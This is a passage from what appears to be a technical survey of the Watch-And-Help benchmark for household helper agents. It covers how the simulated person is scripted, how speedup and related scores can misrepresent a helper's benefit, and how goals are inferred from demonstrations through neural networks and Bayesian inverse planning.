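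More recent work suggests that an agent may not follow a person's preferences even when it has them stored. In *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025), language-model agents sometimes neglected stored information about a person when it conflicted with common sense. Wu and colleagues had seen a similar problem when their model worked from examples without summarizing them. Its placements were generally sensible but not always what the person wanted.

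Researchers have also studied a wider range of preferences. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four reasons for where people keep things: the practicality of the space, habit, which objects belong together, and common sense. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) tests whether a robot can tell when it should not put an object anywhere. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) keeps each task's goal the same and varies how the person wants it done, such as the path the robot's arm should take. WAH's predicates could not represent that last kind of preference, because the final placements would be identical.

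### Whether the person wants help

A WAH goal can't represent a person's wish to be left alone. Smart Help, a later benchmark, addresses one reason for that wish, the effect of unnecessary help on a person's self-esteem.

People's views on unrequested help seem to depend on who offers it and when. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) reports a study of 20 people who worked on tasks with a robot. With a human helper, 14 preferred to ask for help and 6 preferred to receive it unasked. They were more interested in a robot that offered help unasked, but nine had concerns about help that came too quickly. One said an expert would not like a robot to step in very soon. The study is small and its participants were workers, so it is only a rough guide to what people want at home.

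Some newer benchmarks account for this. *Assistance Without Interruption* (2026) treats the person's activity as fixed. The robot has to find useful things to do without disrupting that activity or asking questions, and the paper introduces three measures of how well it does this. This is stricter than WAH, where a helper may get in the main agent's way as long as the pair finishes sooner.

*Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) scores the timing of help separately from its outcome. The test has 20 cases each of guidance, warnings and interaction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was off by an average of 4.1 seconds when giving warnings and 12.6 seconds when giving guidance, but its outcome score was slightly higher for guidance (0.76) than for warnings (0.71), so better timing does not always seem to accompany better outcomes. In WAH, timing matters only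 because it affects the total number of steps, so a helper that is sure of the goal has no reason to wait.

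## Scripting the simulated person

The speedups in Watch-And-Help depend heavily on the program that plays Alice. If she searches slowly when she is alone, for example, a helper can save more time. Puig and colleagues wrote a planner meant to do chores about as well as a person and to keep going when another agent moves things around.

### Why not imitate real people

The obvious alternative was to record people and train a neural network to copy them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues had done this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simple game based on *Overcooked* in which two cooks put onions in a pot and serve the soup. They collected about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens, then trained networks to predict which of six actions a person would take next. In three of the kitchens, most of these networks played about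 as well as an average person, but in the other two they did significantly worse.

The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position. Two other weaknesses were harder to fix. A clone learns only from situations in the recordings, so it can go wrong when a new partner leads it into an unfamiliar one. It also doesn't adapt to its partner during a game, as the real players did.

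Puig and colleagues concluded that imitation would not work reliably for complex tasks in homes that agents can only partly see. This judgement about feasibility is plausible. The *Overcooked* kitchens are small and fully visible to the players, whereas an agent in VirtualHome has far more actions to choose from and must search for most of what it needs. A recording of where a person looked for a wine glass also doesn't show where else they thought it might be.

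A planner can also attempt a new goal without new recordings. According to Puig and colleagues' code page, a planner produced the demonstrations for the Watch phase too. So a planner plays Alice while the helper watches her and, except in the trials with real people, while the helper assists her.

### A wine glass, step by step

Suppose Alice is in the kitchen and wants one wine glass on the dinner table. The glass is in a closed cabinet in the living room. At every step of the episode, the planner goes through the following loop.

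1. **See the room.** The planner receives a list of the objects in the kitchen, apart from those in closed containers. The wine glass is not on it.
2. **Update the belief.** The planner knows that the glass exists but not where it is, so it keeps a probability for each possible location. At first these are all equal. With ten possible locations, each has a probability of 10%. If Alice opens a kitchen cabinet and finds only an apple, the probability for that cabinet falls to zero and the other nine rise to about 11%.
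3. **Sample a possible home.** The planner draws a location for each unseen object from these probabilities, which gives it a complete imaginary home to plan in. Say it puts the glass in the living-room cabinet. It keeps this guess until an observation contradicts it. Otherwise Alice might turn round at every step as the imagined glass jumped from room to room.
4. **Choose the next placement.** The planner lists the placements that are still missing from the goal and possible in the imagined home. Each one names a particular object, such as glass 27 on table 31. If Alice also needs two plates, the planner has to decide what to fetch first. It uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries out many possible orders in simulation and spends more of its trials on the ones that have gone well so far.
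5. **Find the actions.** *Regression planning* then searches backward from the chosen placement. To put the glass on the table, Alice must be holding it. To pick it up, she must be near the cabinet, and the cabinet must be open. To open it, she must first walk there. She can start walking now, so the search stops.
6. **Take the first action.** Alice walks one metre towards the living room, and the loop starts again.

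When Alice opens the living-room cabinet and sees the glass, the backward search stops at "grab" instead of "walk". If the glass isn't there, the planner rules out the cabinet and samples a new location. If the helper has already put the glass on the table, the planner removes that placement from its list only once Alice is in the same room and can see it.

Replanning takes about 0.05 seconds on average, or 12.5 seconds over a full 250-step episode. The hierarchical design makes it this fast because the tree search considers only the order of the placements.

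Nothing in the loop gives Alice a reason to use a step closing containers, so a separate rule added to the tree search makes her do it. After finding only the apple, for example, she shuts the kitchen cabinet before moving on.

The planner's limits are also meant to make Alice more like a person. Tree search finds better plans if it runs longer, but Puig and colleagues stop it after a set number of simulations, each looking only a certain number of steps ahead. Alice's plans are therefore reasonably efficient but not the best possible. Researchers call this *bounded rationality*, meaning that an agent pursues its goal sensibly but with limited capacity to think. Anyone using the planner can change these limits to make Alice more or less efficient.

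### How much it resembles a person

Puig and colleagues checked the planner's realism in two ways. First, they had six people control Alice in 30 of the test tasks without a helper. Two people did each task, and the researchers averaged their step counts. The participants had the same view and actions as the planner, knew the exact goal, and were told to finish as fast as possible. They took slightly fewer steps than the planner, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .11).

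Second, eight other people watched replays of the same tasks, in which either a person or the planner controlled Alice. Each watched 15 videos and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the character behaved like a human with that goal. They were asked to judge the actions and ignore the animation. The human videos averaged 3.72 and the planner's 3.38, again not a significant difference (p = .19).

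Puig and colleagues take this as evidence that the planner behaves similarly to a person, but the results support a weaker conclusion. A p-value of .19 means that if raters saw no difference between the two, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in five, which doesn't show that the gap is zero. The published averages and test result imply a 95% confidence interval for the human lead of roughly −0.2 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale, so people might look no more human than the planner, or almost a point more human. With this much variation, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.7 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

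Both results also lean in the same direction, and the raters' comments help explain why. The raters noticed that people sometimes looked more efficient because they didn't search unlikely places or keep going back and forth between rooms. The planner occasionally searched the rooms in a strange order, which Puig and colleagues attribute to its bounded rationality and the randomness in its plans. The equal starting probabilities probably also contribute, since most people would look for a wine glass in the kitchen before the bathroom.

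The human videos did not score very highly either. A person choosing actions from a menu may look mechanical, which would make it easier for a planner to seem equally human.

### A person who never changes her mind

Both checks had Alice working alone, so neither tested how realistically she reacts to a helper. She replans constantly but never changes her goal, for example by deciding halfway through that she would prefer water glasses. She also doesn't slow down from tiredness or mind if the helper takes over the whole job.

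Alice can also get stuck repeating a task when the helper undoes it. In one example from the 2020 paper, the helper wrongly infers that the wine glass belongs in the dishwasher. Alice puts it on the table, the helper takes it away, and Alice fetches it back, and this continues until time runs out. Her planner doesn't infer the helper's goal, so it plans to put the glass back each time it is moved. A real participant with the same helper placed everything else first and came back to the glass at the end.

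Alice's stubbornness makes a mistaken helper look worse than it would with a person who works around its mistakes, while her indifference to being helped makes an intrusive helper look better than it would with a person who minds. The trials with real people, covered in a later section, give some idea of the first effect. Speedup reflects a person's annoyance only if it makes them take more steps.

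One response is to put the person's feelings into the helper's training. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Help*, give the helper the reward

R_helper = R_goal + λ · R_emotion,

where R_goal rewards progress on the main agent's goal, R_emotion reflects how the main agent would feel about the helper's action, and λ sets how much those feelings matter. Their main agent has physical limits, such as a maximum weight it can lift, but it still follows an expert planner with complete information. If the helper learns to hold back, it does so because of the formula. The simulated person never pushes it away.

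*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots that may ask the person questions, applies a similar fixed penalty for interruptions. It divides the robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions the robot asks per step. A robot that gives the right help 80% of the time and asks a question every second step scores 0.8 / 1.5, or 0.53. The penalty is the same whether the person enjoys the conversation or is trying to rest.

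Another response is to simulate a more complicated person. In *COOPERA*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025), including Watch-And-Help's first author, Xavier Puig, complain that simulated people in robotics lack the variability of real ones. They use a language model to give ten simulated people personalities, habits and a new intention for each hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. One person may start the day by reading and another by cleaning. At the end of each day, the person gives the robot feedback on its help.

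Ma and colleagues mainly tested whether these simulated people were distinct and behaved in keeping with their profiles. A classifier identified them from their intentions with 99.5% accuracy, and participants in user studies scored 76% on multiple-choice questions and 71% on a matching task. The classifier's accuracy may be unrealistically high, because real people living in similar homes would probably be harder to tell apart.

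People seem to find a simulated person more convincing if it can change course. In *UXSim* (2026), which simulates people using a search engine, ten graduate students gave one simulator 4.1 out of 5 for human-likeness and a rule-based one 1.9. Many said the first seemed human because it could "change its mind" after a bad search. However, its logs also included its written "thoughts", which may have influenced their ratings.

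More flexible simulated people can be unrealistic in new ways. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared simulated users with 45 real participants and found that the simulated users made similar kinds of mistakes but spoke to the assistant much more often. A planner's faults, by contrast, are easy to trace because each one comes from a particular rule or setting. That is a good reason to keep using a planner to compare two helpers on a short task such as laying a table, but a planner is a poor substitute for a person when testing whether anyone would want the help.

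### The same planner on both sides

The other main objection is that the goal-inference model in WAH was never trained or tested on how real people do chores. It learned from the planner's demonstrations, and Puig and colleagues then tested it on more of them.

The overlap is greater in Online Watch-And-Help. Puig and colleagues use the planner to control the main agent, and their helper, NOPA, uses the same planner to predict what the main agent would do next under each candidate goal. NOPA rejects a candidate goal if the main agent's action doesn't match the prediction. This suits a main agent that runs on the planner, but a person who stops to straighten a chair could make NOPA reject the correct goal.

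This makes NOPA's planner-based check look more effective than it otherwise would. Without that check, NOPA's speedup was significantly lower. The helper's predictions don't match its partner's behaviour perfectly, because the tree search involves chance and two runs can produce different plans. But the helper still starts with a much better model of its partner than it would have of a stranger.

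The *Overcooked* experiments show how much this can matter. Carroll and colleagues gave a planning agent the exact model that controlled its partner, and the pair did well. When they instead gave it a clone trained on different recordings of people playing the same game, the agent got stuck in loops with its partner, and the pair sometimes did much worse.

One reply is that NOPA also worked with people. In a trial with ten participants, its speedup did not differ significantly from its speedup with the planner (p = .40), though a sample that small could easily miss a real difference. Another reply is that an imperfect model can be useful, as Carroll and colleagues found. In their study with 60 people, agents trained with a clone did better overall than agents trained only with other agents, although the advantage was smaller than in simulation.

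The second reply comes from Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), whose *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* also infers goals by assuming that the person is a planner with limited search. In their model, the amount of search varies at random each time the person plans, so they sometimes act on a short-sighted plan and have to backtrack. The method was tested on behaviour that this model had not produced, including 30 attempts by each of five people. The table gives the share of cases in which the method ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter point.

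| Source of the behaviour | Collecting gems in a maze (3 possible goals) | Spelling words with blocks (5 possible goals) |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed planner | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| A planner that gives up searching sooner | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| A planner with a different way of estimating distance to the goal | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| An optimal planner | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five people | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The method did slightly better with people than with its own planner in the maze, and 14 percentage points worse with the blocks. In both cases it did far better than guessing. This makes it unlikely that NOPA's results depend entirely on the shared planner. However, these puzzles had three or five possible goals and O-WAH has 661, so a helper with a wrong model of the person could infer many more wrong goals there.

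A more direct test would keep the helper the same and change the program that plays the person. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests language-model agents that work with a user, did this with four simulated users. One agent's success rate ranged from 26.7% to 40.0% depending on the user, compared with 15.0% when it worked alone. Puig and colleagues did not try a second planner as the main agent in O-WAH, so it is unclear how much NOPA's speedup would change with a different one.

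## Scoring the helper, and detecting help that hurts

Suppose Alice takes 100 steps to lay a table alone, and 60 steps with a helper in the same apartment with the same starting arrangement. The benchmark papers would score this result in several different ways, and some of those scores can make a harmful helper look useful.

### One episode, several scores

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
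| Success | Was every goal predicate true before time ran out? | Yes |
| Speedup | 100 / 60 − 1 | 0.67 |
| Efficiency improvement | (100 − 60) / 100 | 40% |
| Cumulative reward | 1 − 0.004 × 60 | 0.76, compared with 0.60 alone |

Speedup divides the 40 saved steps by the length of the joint episode, and efficiency improvement divides them by the larger of the two step counts, here Alice's 100. If S is the speedup and EI the efficiency improvement, then

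EI = S / (1 + S) and S = EI / (1 − EI).

A pair that works twice as fast as Alice alone has a speedup of 1.0 and an efficiency improvement of 50%. Speedup divides the steps saved by the pair's step count, while efficiency improvement divides them by the larger of the two step counts, so the scores differ only when the helper saves time. If Alice takes 100 steps alone and the pair takes 125, both scores are −0.2, or −20%.

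Watch-And-Help's cumulative reward combines success and speed. It subtracts 0.004 for every step and adds 1 for reaching the goal, so success at step 100 scores 0.6, success at step 250 scores 0, and failure scores −1. Over many episodes, the average reward equals the success rate minus 0.004 times the average episode length, with failures counted as 250 steps. Raising the success rate by one percentage point therefore adds as much reward as shortening the average episode by 2.5 steps. The designers' choice of numbers sets this trade-off, and someone who especially dislikes unfinished tasks might choose a different one.

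TDW-MAT and CHAIC instead use the transport rate, which is the share of targets delivered within the time limit. A team that delivers all of them scores 1.0 whether it finishes early or just before the limit.

Efficiency improvement also works here, but a higher score is now better, so the larger score, which the gain is divided by, is usually the team's. In TDW-MAT, one rule-based agent delivered 0.43 of the targets and two delivered 0.61. The gain of 0.18, divided by 0.61, is an improvement of about 30%. Most readers would probably expect a "percentage improvement" to mean 0.18 divided by 0.43, or 42%.

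### Averaging can turn no benefit into a benefit

Averaging speedup across tasks favours erratic helpers, because speedup has no upper limit but can't fall below −1. If a helper cuts one task from 100 steps to 50 but stretches another from 50 to 100, Alice takes 150 steps in total with or without it, yet its speedups are 1.0 and −0.5, which average 0.25. Efficiency improvement treats gains and losses symmetrically, so the same helper scores +50% and −50%, which average zero.

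*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way of training language models to infer goals, and reports a similar result in a study with real people. One of the helpers in the study used a small model, Qwen3-4B, without that training. The table shows the average number of steps for each task.

| Task | Person alone | With the Qwen3-4B helper | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 56 | 23.7% |
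| 5 | 47 | 58 | −18.5% |
| 8 | 47 | 43 | 9.2% |
| 13 | 114 | 119 | −3.9% |
| All four | 278 | 276 | 2.6% (average) |

The average speedup is positive even though two of the four tasks took longer with the helper. Across all four tasks, the helper saved two of 278 steps, a speedup of 0.7%. The standard error of the average speedup was 9 percentage points, so neither figure is good evidence of a benefit.

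C-WAH has a milder version of this problem. Zhang and colleagues, who built the language-model agent CoELA, report each team's average steps and its percentage improvement over one planner working alone. Recomputing the percentages from the average steps gives slightly different figures from the reported ones.

| Team and input | Average steps | Speedup from the averages | Improvement from the averages | Reported improvement |
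|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planner, symbolic | 111 | – | – | – |
| Two planners, symbolic | 75 | 0.48 | 32% | 33% |
| Planner and CoELA, symbolic | 59 | 0.88 | 47% | 45% |
| Two CoELA agents, symbolic | 57 | 0.95 | 49% | 49% |
| One planner, images | 141 | – | – | – |
| Two planners, images | 103 | 0.37 | 27% | 26% |
| Planner and CoELA, images | 94 | 0.50 | 33% | 34% |
| Two CoELA agents, images | 92 | 0.53 | 35% | 34% |

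Rounding could explain all the differences except the one between 47% and 45%. The most likely explanation for that one is that Zhang and colleagues calculated a percentage for each task and then averaged the percentages.

The differences are larger in TDW-MAT. On the food task with images, a rule-based agent paired with a CoELA agent delivered 0.79 of the targets, and the reported improvement was 39%. Two CoELA agents delivered more, 0.82, but their reported improvement was lower, at 38%. Two agents running unmodified Llama 2 delivered 0.53 across both tasks, compared with 0.43 for one rule-based agent. Those averages imply an improvement of 19%, but the reported figure is 10%.

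Both ways of averaging are valid. The average of the percentages describes the benefit on a typical task, while the ratio of the averages describes the total time saved and gives long tasks more weight. A paper should state which one it uses, and ideally publish the number of steps for each task so that readers can calculate the other.

### What step counts and time limits hide

WAH stops every episode at 250 steps. Suppose Alice can set the table alone in 240 steps, but a mistaken helper keeps undoing her work and she never finishes. The joint episode ends at 250 steps, for a speedup of −0.04, which is the same score she would get if the helper had only delayed her by ten steps.

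The 250-step limit can also understate how much a helper contributes. If Alice would need 400 steps alone and takes 200 with a helper, the true speedup is 1.0. But her run alone stops at 250 steps, so the recorded speedup is 0.25.

The C-WAH experiments in *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) stop at 250 steps, as the original ones did, but those in *ELHPlan* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stop at 150. One planner working alone averaged 111 steps under the longer limit, so a limit of 150 would probably cut off some of its runs and make a partner look less valuable. This matters less for the *ELHPlan* results, because they compare teams only with other teams, and the better teams average about 50 steps.

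Their results also show that a step count leaves out the time a helper spends planning. With both systems using GPT-4o, the earlier system REVECA finished in 49.7 steps and ELHPlan in 54.1, but REVECA took 411 seconds to generate its plans and ELHPlan took 79. Someone laying a table would probably notice REVECA's extra five and a half minutes more than ELHPlan's four extra steps.

One alternative is to measure time directly. *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts C-WAH and TDW-MAT so that each physical action and message uses up part of an execution-time budget. A long walk can then use more of the budget than picking up a fork, although the result depends on how accurately the researchers set these amounts.

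### A slow partner makes a helper look better

Both speedup and efficiency improvement depend on how well the main agent does alone. Suprabha, Nagesh and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cooperation in Collaborative Embodied AI*, ran pairs of CoELA agents on ten C-WAH episodes with several small language models and different prompts. The last column of the table is an estimate calculated from the other two figures.

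| Model for both agents | Steps together | Reported improvement over one agent | Implied steps alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, revised prompts | 64.6 | 32% | about 95 |
| Gemma 3, revised prompts | 65.5 | 47% | about 124 |
| Mistral, original prompts | 97.1 | 32% | about 143 |

The Llama and Gemma pairs worked almost equally fast, but the Gemma pair's improvement looks much larger because one Gemma agent was so slow alone. The Mistral pair has the same improvement as the Llama pair even though it took 50% more steps. For choosing a pair of robots, the number of steps they take together is more useful than the improvement, which better measures how much one agent needed the other.

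Suprabha and colleagues also use "efficiency improvement" for the gain from better prompts. The 22% in their abstract comes from comparing two Gemma pairs with different prompts, so it doesn't measure the benefit of having a partner.

The C-WAH table above compares every team with a single planner, even the team of two CoELA agents. That team's 49% improvement therefore combines the benefit of a second agent with any difference in skill between CoELA and the planner. The mixed team is a cleaner test of CoELA as a partner because it keeps the original planner. The planner averaged 111 steps alone, 75 with a second planner, and 59 with a CoELA agent, so CoELA was the better partner.

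Sometimes there is no usable single-agent baseline. In some of Cai and colleagues' tasks, certain objects take two agents to carry, and the agents find this out only when they try to pick one up. An agent working alone would fail every time, so a speedup would mostly reflect the time limit. Cai and colleagues instead report how often the pair succeeds. Their method completed 99.3% of the cooperative tasks in C-WAH and 58.3% in TDW-MAT.

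### Why *MindZero*'s percentages don't belong beside the earlier ratios

*MindZero* uses O-WAH, the version without a demonstration, and defines speedup as T_human / T_collab − 1. T_human is the time the task takes when the helper stands still, and T_collab is the time when it helps. Puig and colleagues used essentially the same formula in 2023, but their baseline was the main agent working alone. *MindZero*'s best household result with a simulated person, 19.1%, would be 0.191 in their notation.

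Converting the units doesn't make the scores comparable, because the tests differ in other ways.

| | O-WAH in 2023 | O-WAH in *MindZero* |
|---|---|---|
| Test episodes | 100 | 16 |
| Types of task | Five | Four |
| View of the home | Complete | Partial |
| Speedup of a helper given the true goal | 1.29 | Not among the reported results |

The last row matters most. When given the true goal, the 2023 helper reached a speedup of 1.29, so 0.191 would be a poor result in that test. In *MindZero*'s version, where objects may be out of sight, even a helper that knows the goal might fall well short of 1.29. Without that helper's speedup, we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.191 and 1.29 comes from errors about the goal and how much from the harder conditions.

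Comparisons within *MindZero* are safer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used the same planner to turn each model's inferred goals into actions, so the increase from 2.3% for the untrained Qwen3-4B to 19.1% for the trained version should mostly reflect better inference. The test was still small, with only sixteen episodes, each run three times.

### A capable helper with the wrong goal

To find out what happens when a helper infers the wrong goal, Puig and colleagues gave their WAH planner a random goal instead of the one it had inferred. The planner could still search rooms, open cupboards and carry objects as well as before, but it was counterproductive because it frequently undid what Alice had already achieved. The two agents' goals conflicted in 40% of episodes.

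For the two activities labelled "Put Groceries" and "Set Meal", the figure was 65%. If "Set Meal" refers to preparing a meal, this is probably because both activities involve the same foods and drinks but different destinations. A helper that mistakes one goal for the other picks up the objects Alice needs but takes them to the wrong place.

Less capable helpers did less damage. One helper had learned by trial and error both to choose placements and to carry them out. It usually picked up the right object but failed to put it where it belonged, and it did no better than a helper taking random actions. The random helper's results did not differ significantly from those of Alice working alone (p = .17), and it sometimes sped her up by opening cupboards.

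A small positive speedup is therefore weak evidence that a helper has inferred anything about the goal. Better planning can also make a helper more harmful if its goal inference doesn't improve as well. Even if a clumsy robot's mistakes did little harm in testing, a more capable robot's mistakes could do much more.

An average speedup may not show the harm a helper does by pursuing the wrong goal. In *MindZero*'s household test, the random-goal helper had a speedup of −2.2%. It may have hardly affected the main agent, or it may have helped on some tasks and got in the way on others.

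A helper with the right goal can also get in the way. Puig and colleagues' planners choose which object to move next without accounting for the other agent's path, so the helper sometimes blocks Alice by accident. The helper can leave her with a false belief too. If Alice has seen a plate on the counter and the helper moves it while she is in another room, she may walk back to the counter for it. Speedup reflects the wasted steps but doesn't show what caused them.

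### Faster on average, but less likely to finish

The clearest mixed result comes from WAH's second test set, where each goal combines two household activities. The best helper, a planner using its inferred goal, achieved a speedup of 0.21, but the success rate fell from 95.4% when Alice worked alone to 88.6% with the helper. Over five runs of each of the 100 tasks, that is about 57 failures with the helper, compared with 23 without it.

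Puig and colleagues attribute the helper's poorer performance on these tasks to less accurate goal inference. A helper that infers only part of a mixed goal correctly could produce this pattern, because it saves time on the objects it is right about, but one object in dispute is enough to make the episode fail.

The helper's benefit is much less clear from the cumulative reward than from speedup alone. A drop of 6.8 percentage points in success lowers the cumulative reward by 0.068, so the pair must shorten the average episode by 17 steps to make up for it. A speedup of 0.21 saves about 17% of Alice's steps. The gain and the loss cancel out if she averages about 98 steps alone, and the helper raises the reward if she takes longer. This estimate is rough because it treats the average speedup as a ratio of averages.

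With this helper, the failure rate rises from 4.6% to 11.4%, but the task finishes sooner when it succeeds. Someone with guests on the way might reasonably turn the helper down, whatever its reward. WAH's main chart shows this tradeoff by plotting success rate against speedup, so a good helper has to beat Alice alone on both.

### What to report alongside speedup

A paper should report the success rate and speedup together, along with the number of tasks on which the person was slower with help. It should also compare the helper with several others, some with more information and some with less. Watch-And-Help (Puig et al., 2020) included most of the useful comparisons.

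| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Alice alone and a helper taking random actions | The benefit or harm of having a second agent that doesn't understand the task |
| The same planner with a random goal and with its inferred goal | How much the helper gains from inferring the goal |
| The same planner with its inferred goal and with the true goal | How much its mistakes about the goal cost |
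| A helper with the true goal and one that also knows where everything is | How much time the helper loses by searching |

In WAH, the planner with the true goal is also given the placement Alice will pursue next, so it can choose a different one. Its advantage over the planner with an inferred goal therefore overstates how much mistakes about the goal hurt performance.

These comparisons take little extra work in WAH, because its code page lists ready-made scripts for Alice alone, for planners with the true, inferred and random goals, and for a helper that takes random actions.

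The score of a helper given the true goal, or oracle helper, is also a reference point for the other scores. In O-WAH, the oracle's speedup was 1.29, so a helper with a speedup of 0.65 would achieve about half of what seems possible. The oracle's score is only an estimate of the upper limit, because the oracle uses the same imperfect planner as the other helpers. It is also higher than 1.0, the speedup from halving the time. Two agents can more than halve the time if they start in different places and each collects the objects nearby, and a few very large speedups may also have raised the average.

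A paper should also count the changes that the goal didn't require, because none of these comparisons measures the state in which the home is left. Puig and colleagues did this for NOPA, which normally returns objects that turn out to be unneeded. When they switched this behaviour off, unnecessary changes rose by 11.2%, while the speedup fell only marginally. The speedup doesn't include the time a person would lose putting away the extra forks afterwards.

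## Inferring the goal from one demonstration

Before it can help, a Watch-And-Help helper has to infer a list of goal predicates from one recording of Alice. Puig and colleagues trained a neural network to do this, and it works well when Alice does one household activity but poorly when she combines two. The main alternative is *inverse planning*, a method from cognitive science that compares how well each possible goal would explain Alice's actions. It can recognize a goal without having seen examples of it, but it usually takes far more computation.

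### From scene graphs to thirty counts

Suppose the recording shows Alice putting two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table. The network receives one scene graph per step and processes the graphs as follows.

1. It turns each visible object into a list of 128 numbers. A *Transformer*, a type of neural network that relates the items in a set to each other, updates each object's numbers according to what else is in view. The network then averages the lists, which leaves 128 numbers for the whole scene.
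2. It passes the scenes in order to an *LSTM*, a network with a memory that it updates at every step. The result for a late scene can therefore reflect earlier ones, such as the moment when a plate was still in a cabinet.
3. It averages the LSTM's results over all the steps, so that 128 numbers now represent the whole demonstration.
4. It gives this summary to 30 classifiers, one for each kind of predicate, and each classifier outputs a count. Here, the classifier for plates on the dinner table should output 2, the one for wine glasses on the dinner table 1, and the other 28 zero.

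The network learned from the 5,303 extra demonstrations, all set in the five training apartments, with the correct goal attached to each.

Puig and colleagues measured *precision*, the share of inferred predicates that were in the goal, and *recall*, the share of the goal's predicates that the network inferred.

| What the network received | Activities in the goal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
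| Every scene in the demonstration | One | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Only the last scene | One | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Alice's actions | One | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Nothing (chance level) | One | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Every scene in the demonstration | Two | 0.68 | 0.64 |

With one activity, the network rarely misses a predicate but quite often adds a wrong one. Adding one is probably the worse mistake for a helper, because it may then carry off something Alice needs, whereas if it misses one, she only has to do that part herself.

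The last scene alone reveals a good deal about the goal, because every predicate in it is true by then. But it doesn't show what Alice changed, so an apple that was in the fridge all along looks the same as one she put there. Watching the whole demonstration instead of only the last scene raises recall by 21 percentage points and precision by only 6.

The near-perfect score with actions is less impressive than it looks because an action such as "put plate 12 on table 31" is almost a goal predicate already. The scene graphs contain much the same information, since the plate's relations change when Alice moves it, but the network has to detect that one change among all the objects in view. Averaging over objects and then over time probably makes this harder. A simple program that compared consecutive scene graphs and listed what Alice had moved might well beat the network.

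With symbolic input, the Watch phase is a fairly easy test of understanding a person, because Alice always finishes the task and the helper can see where she left everything. A robot working from camera images would first have to recognize her actions, and the score of 0.99 is based on error-free recognition.

### Why mixed activities confuse the network

The network does worse on goals that mix two activities than it did on single-activity goals when it saw only the last scene. Its precision of 0.68 and recall of 0.64 mean that, for a goal with six predicates, it gets about four right, misses two and adds two wrong ones. These errors help explain why Alice finished fewer of these tasks with the helper than without it.

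Puig and colleagues conclude that the network overfitted to the combinations it saw in training. The first test set also contains new combinations, but each one stays within a single activity. In training, whenever a plate went into the dishwasher, no groceries went into the fridge. A network can exploit that pattern by first identifying the activity and then filling in the counts, but the pattern fails when Alice does both. Because all 30 classifiers use the same summary, misidentifying the activity can affect many of them.

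Mixing activities also makes many more goals possible. Ignoring counts, there are 142 ways to choose four kinds of predicate from a single activity and 5,543 ways to choose four that span exactly two. Training on mixed goals would probably help, but covering them would take many more demonstrations, and a goal spanning three activities would still be new.

### Working backward from a plan

Inverse planning starts from the assumption that people act sensibly to get what they want. If a planner can predict what someone with a given goal would do, an observer can reverse the prediction and infer the goal from the actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed this in 2009 as an account of how people understand each other's actions. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

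P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The last term is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before Alice does anything. The middle term is the *likelihood*, the probability that someone with that goal would take those actions. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1, is the *posterior*.

Suppose Alice is holding a plate and is equally likely to be laying the table or loading the dishwasher. She then takes two steps towards the table. Each step has a probability of 0.8 if she is laying the table and 0.2 if she is loading the dishwasher.

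| | Laying the table | Loading the dishwasher |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood of the first step | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of the second step | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Posterior | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The posterior for laying the table is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.02), or 0.94. If Alice then took a step towards the dishwasher, with the likelihoods reversed, it would fall back to 0.80. The posterior also depends on the prior: if she loads the dishwasher four times as often as she lays the table, the same two steps towards the table give a posterior of only 0.80.

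The likelihoods come from a planner. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), a search algorithm finds the cost of the best plan after each action the person could take. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where a higher β means the person makes fewer mistakes. If turning right instead of left would make Alice's trip to the table two steps longer, and β is 0.7, she is about four times as likely to turn left, which gives the 0.8 and 0.2 in the example. The paper's prior also depends on planning, because it gives more probability to goals with lower-cost plans.

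### People who plan badly

That formula treats each mistake as a random slip in a single action. But people also make mistakes by sensibly following a bad plan. For example, someone who has forgotten that they need a second key may walk all the way to a locked door before turning back.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose model of a person with limited search appeared earlier, tested this in mazes with locked doors and coloured gems. In one example, the character picks up a key, sets off, and then goes back for a second key that it needs to reach the blue gem. When the character turns back, their method's best guess at the goal switches from the yellow gem to the blue one. A method based on random slips still favours the yellow gem, because it assigns a fairly high probability to people undoing their own actions by accident.

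In a small pilot study, eight people watched ten such episodes and judged which gem the character wanted. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the inferences from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method and at 0.51 with those from the slip-based method.

Limited planning also saves time, because the observer only has to extend each imagined plan when the person goes past its end. In the gem mazes, the new method took 3.3 seconds to start up and ranked the correct goal first in 74% of cases. A standard method that tried to work out the best action in every situation in advance took 3,326 seconds, and its answers were no better than guesses.

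### When the person is wrong about the world

A person's actions depend on what they believe as well as what they want. If Alice opens an empty cabinet, she may have thought the wine glass was inside. Her action would be hard to explain with a method that assumed she knew where everything was.

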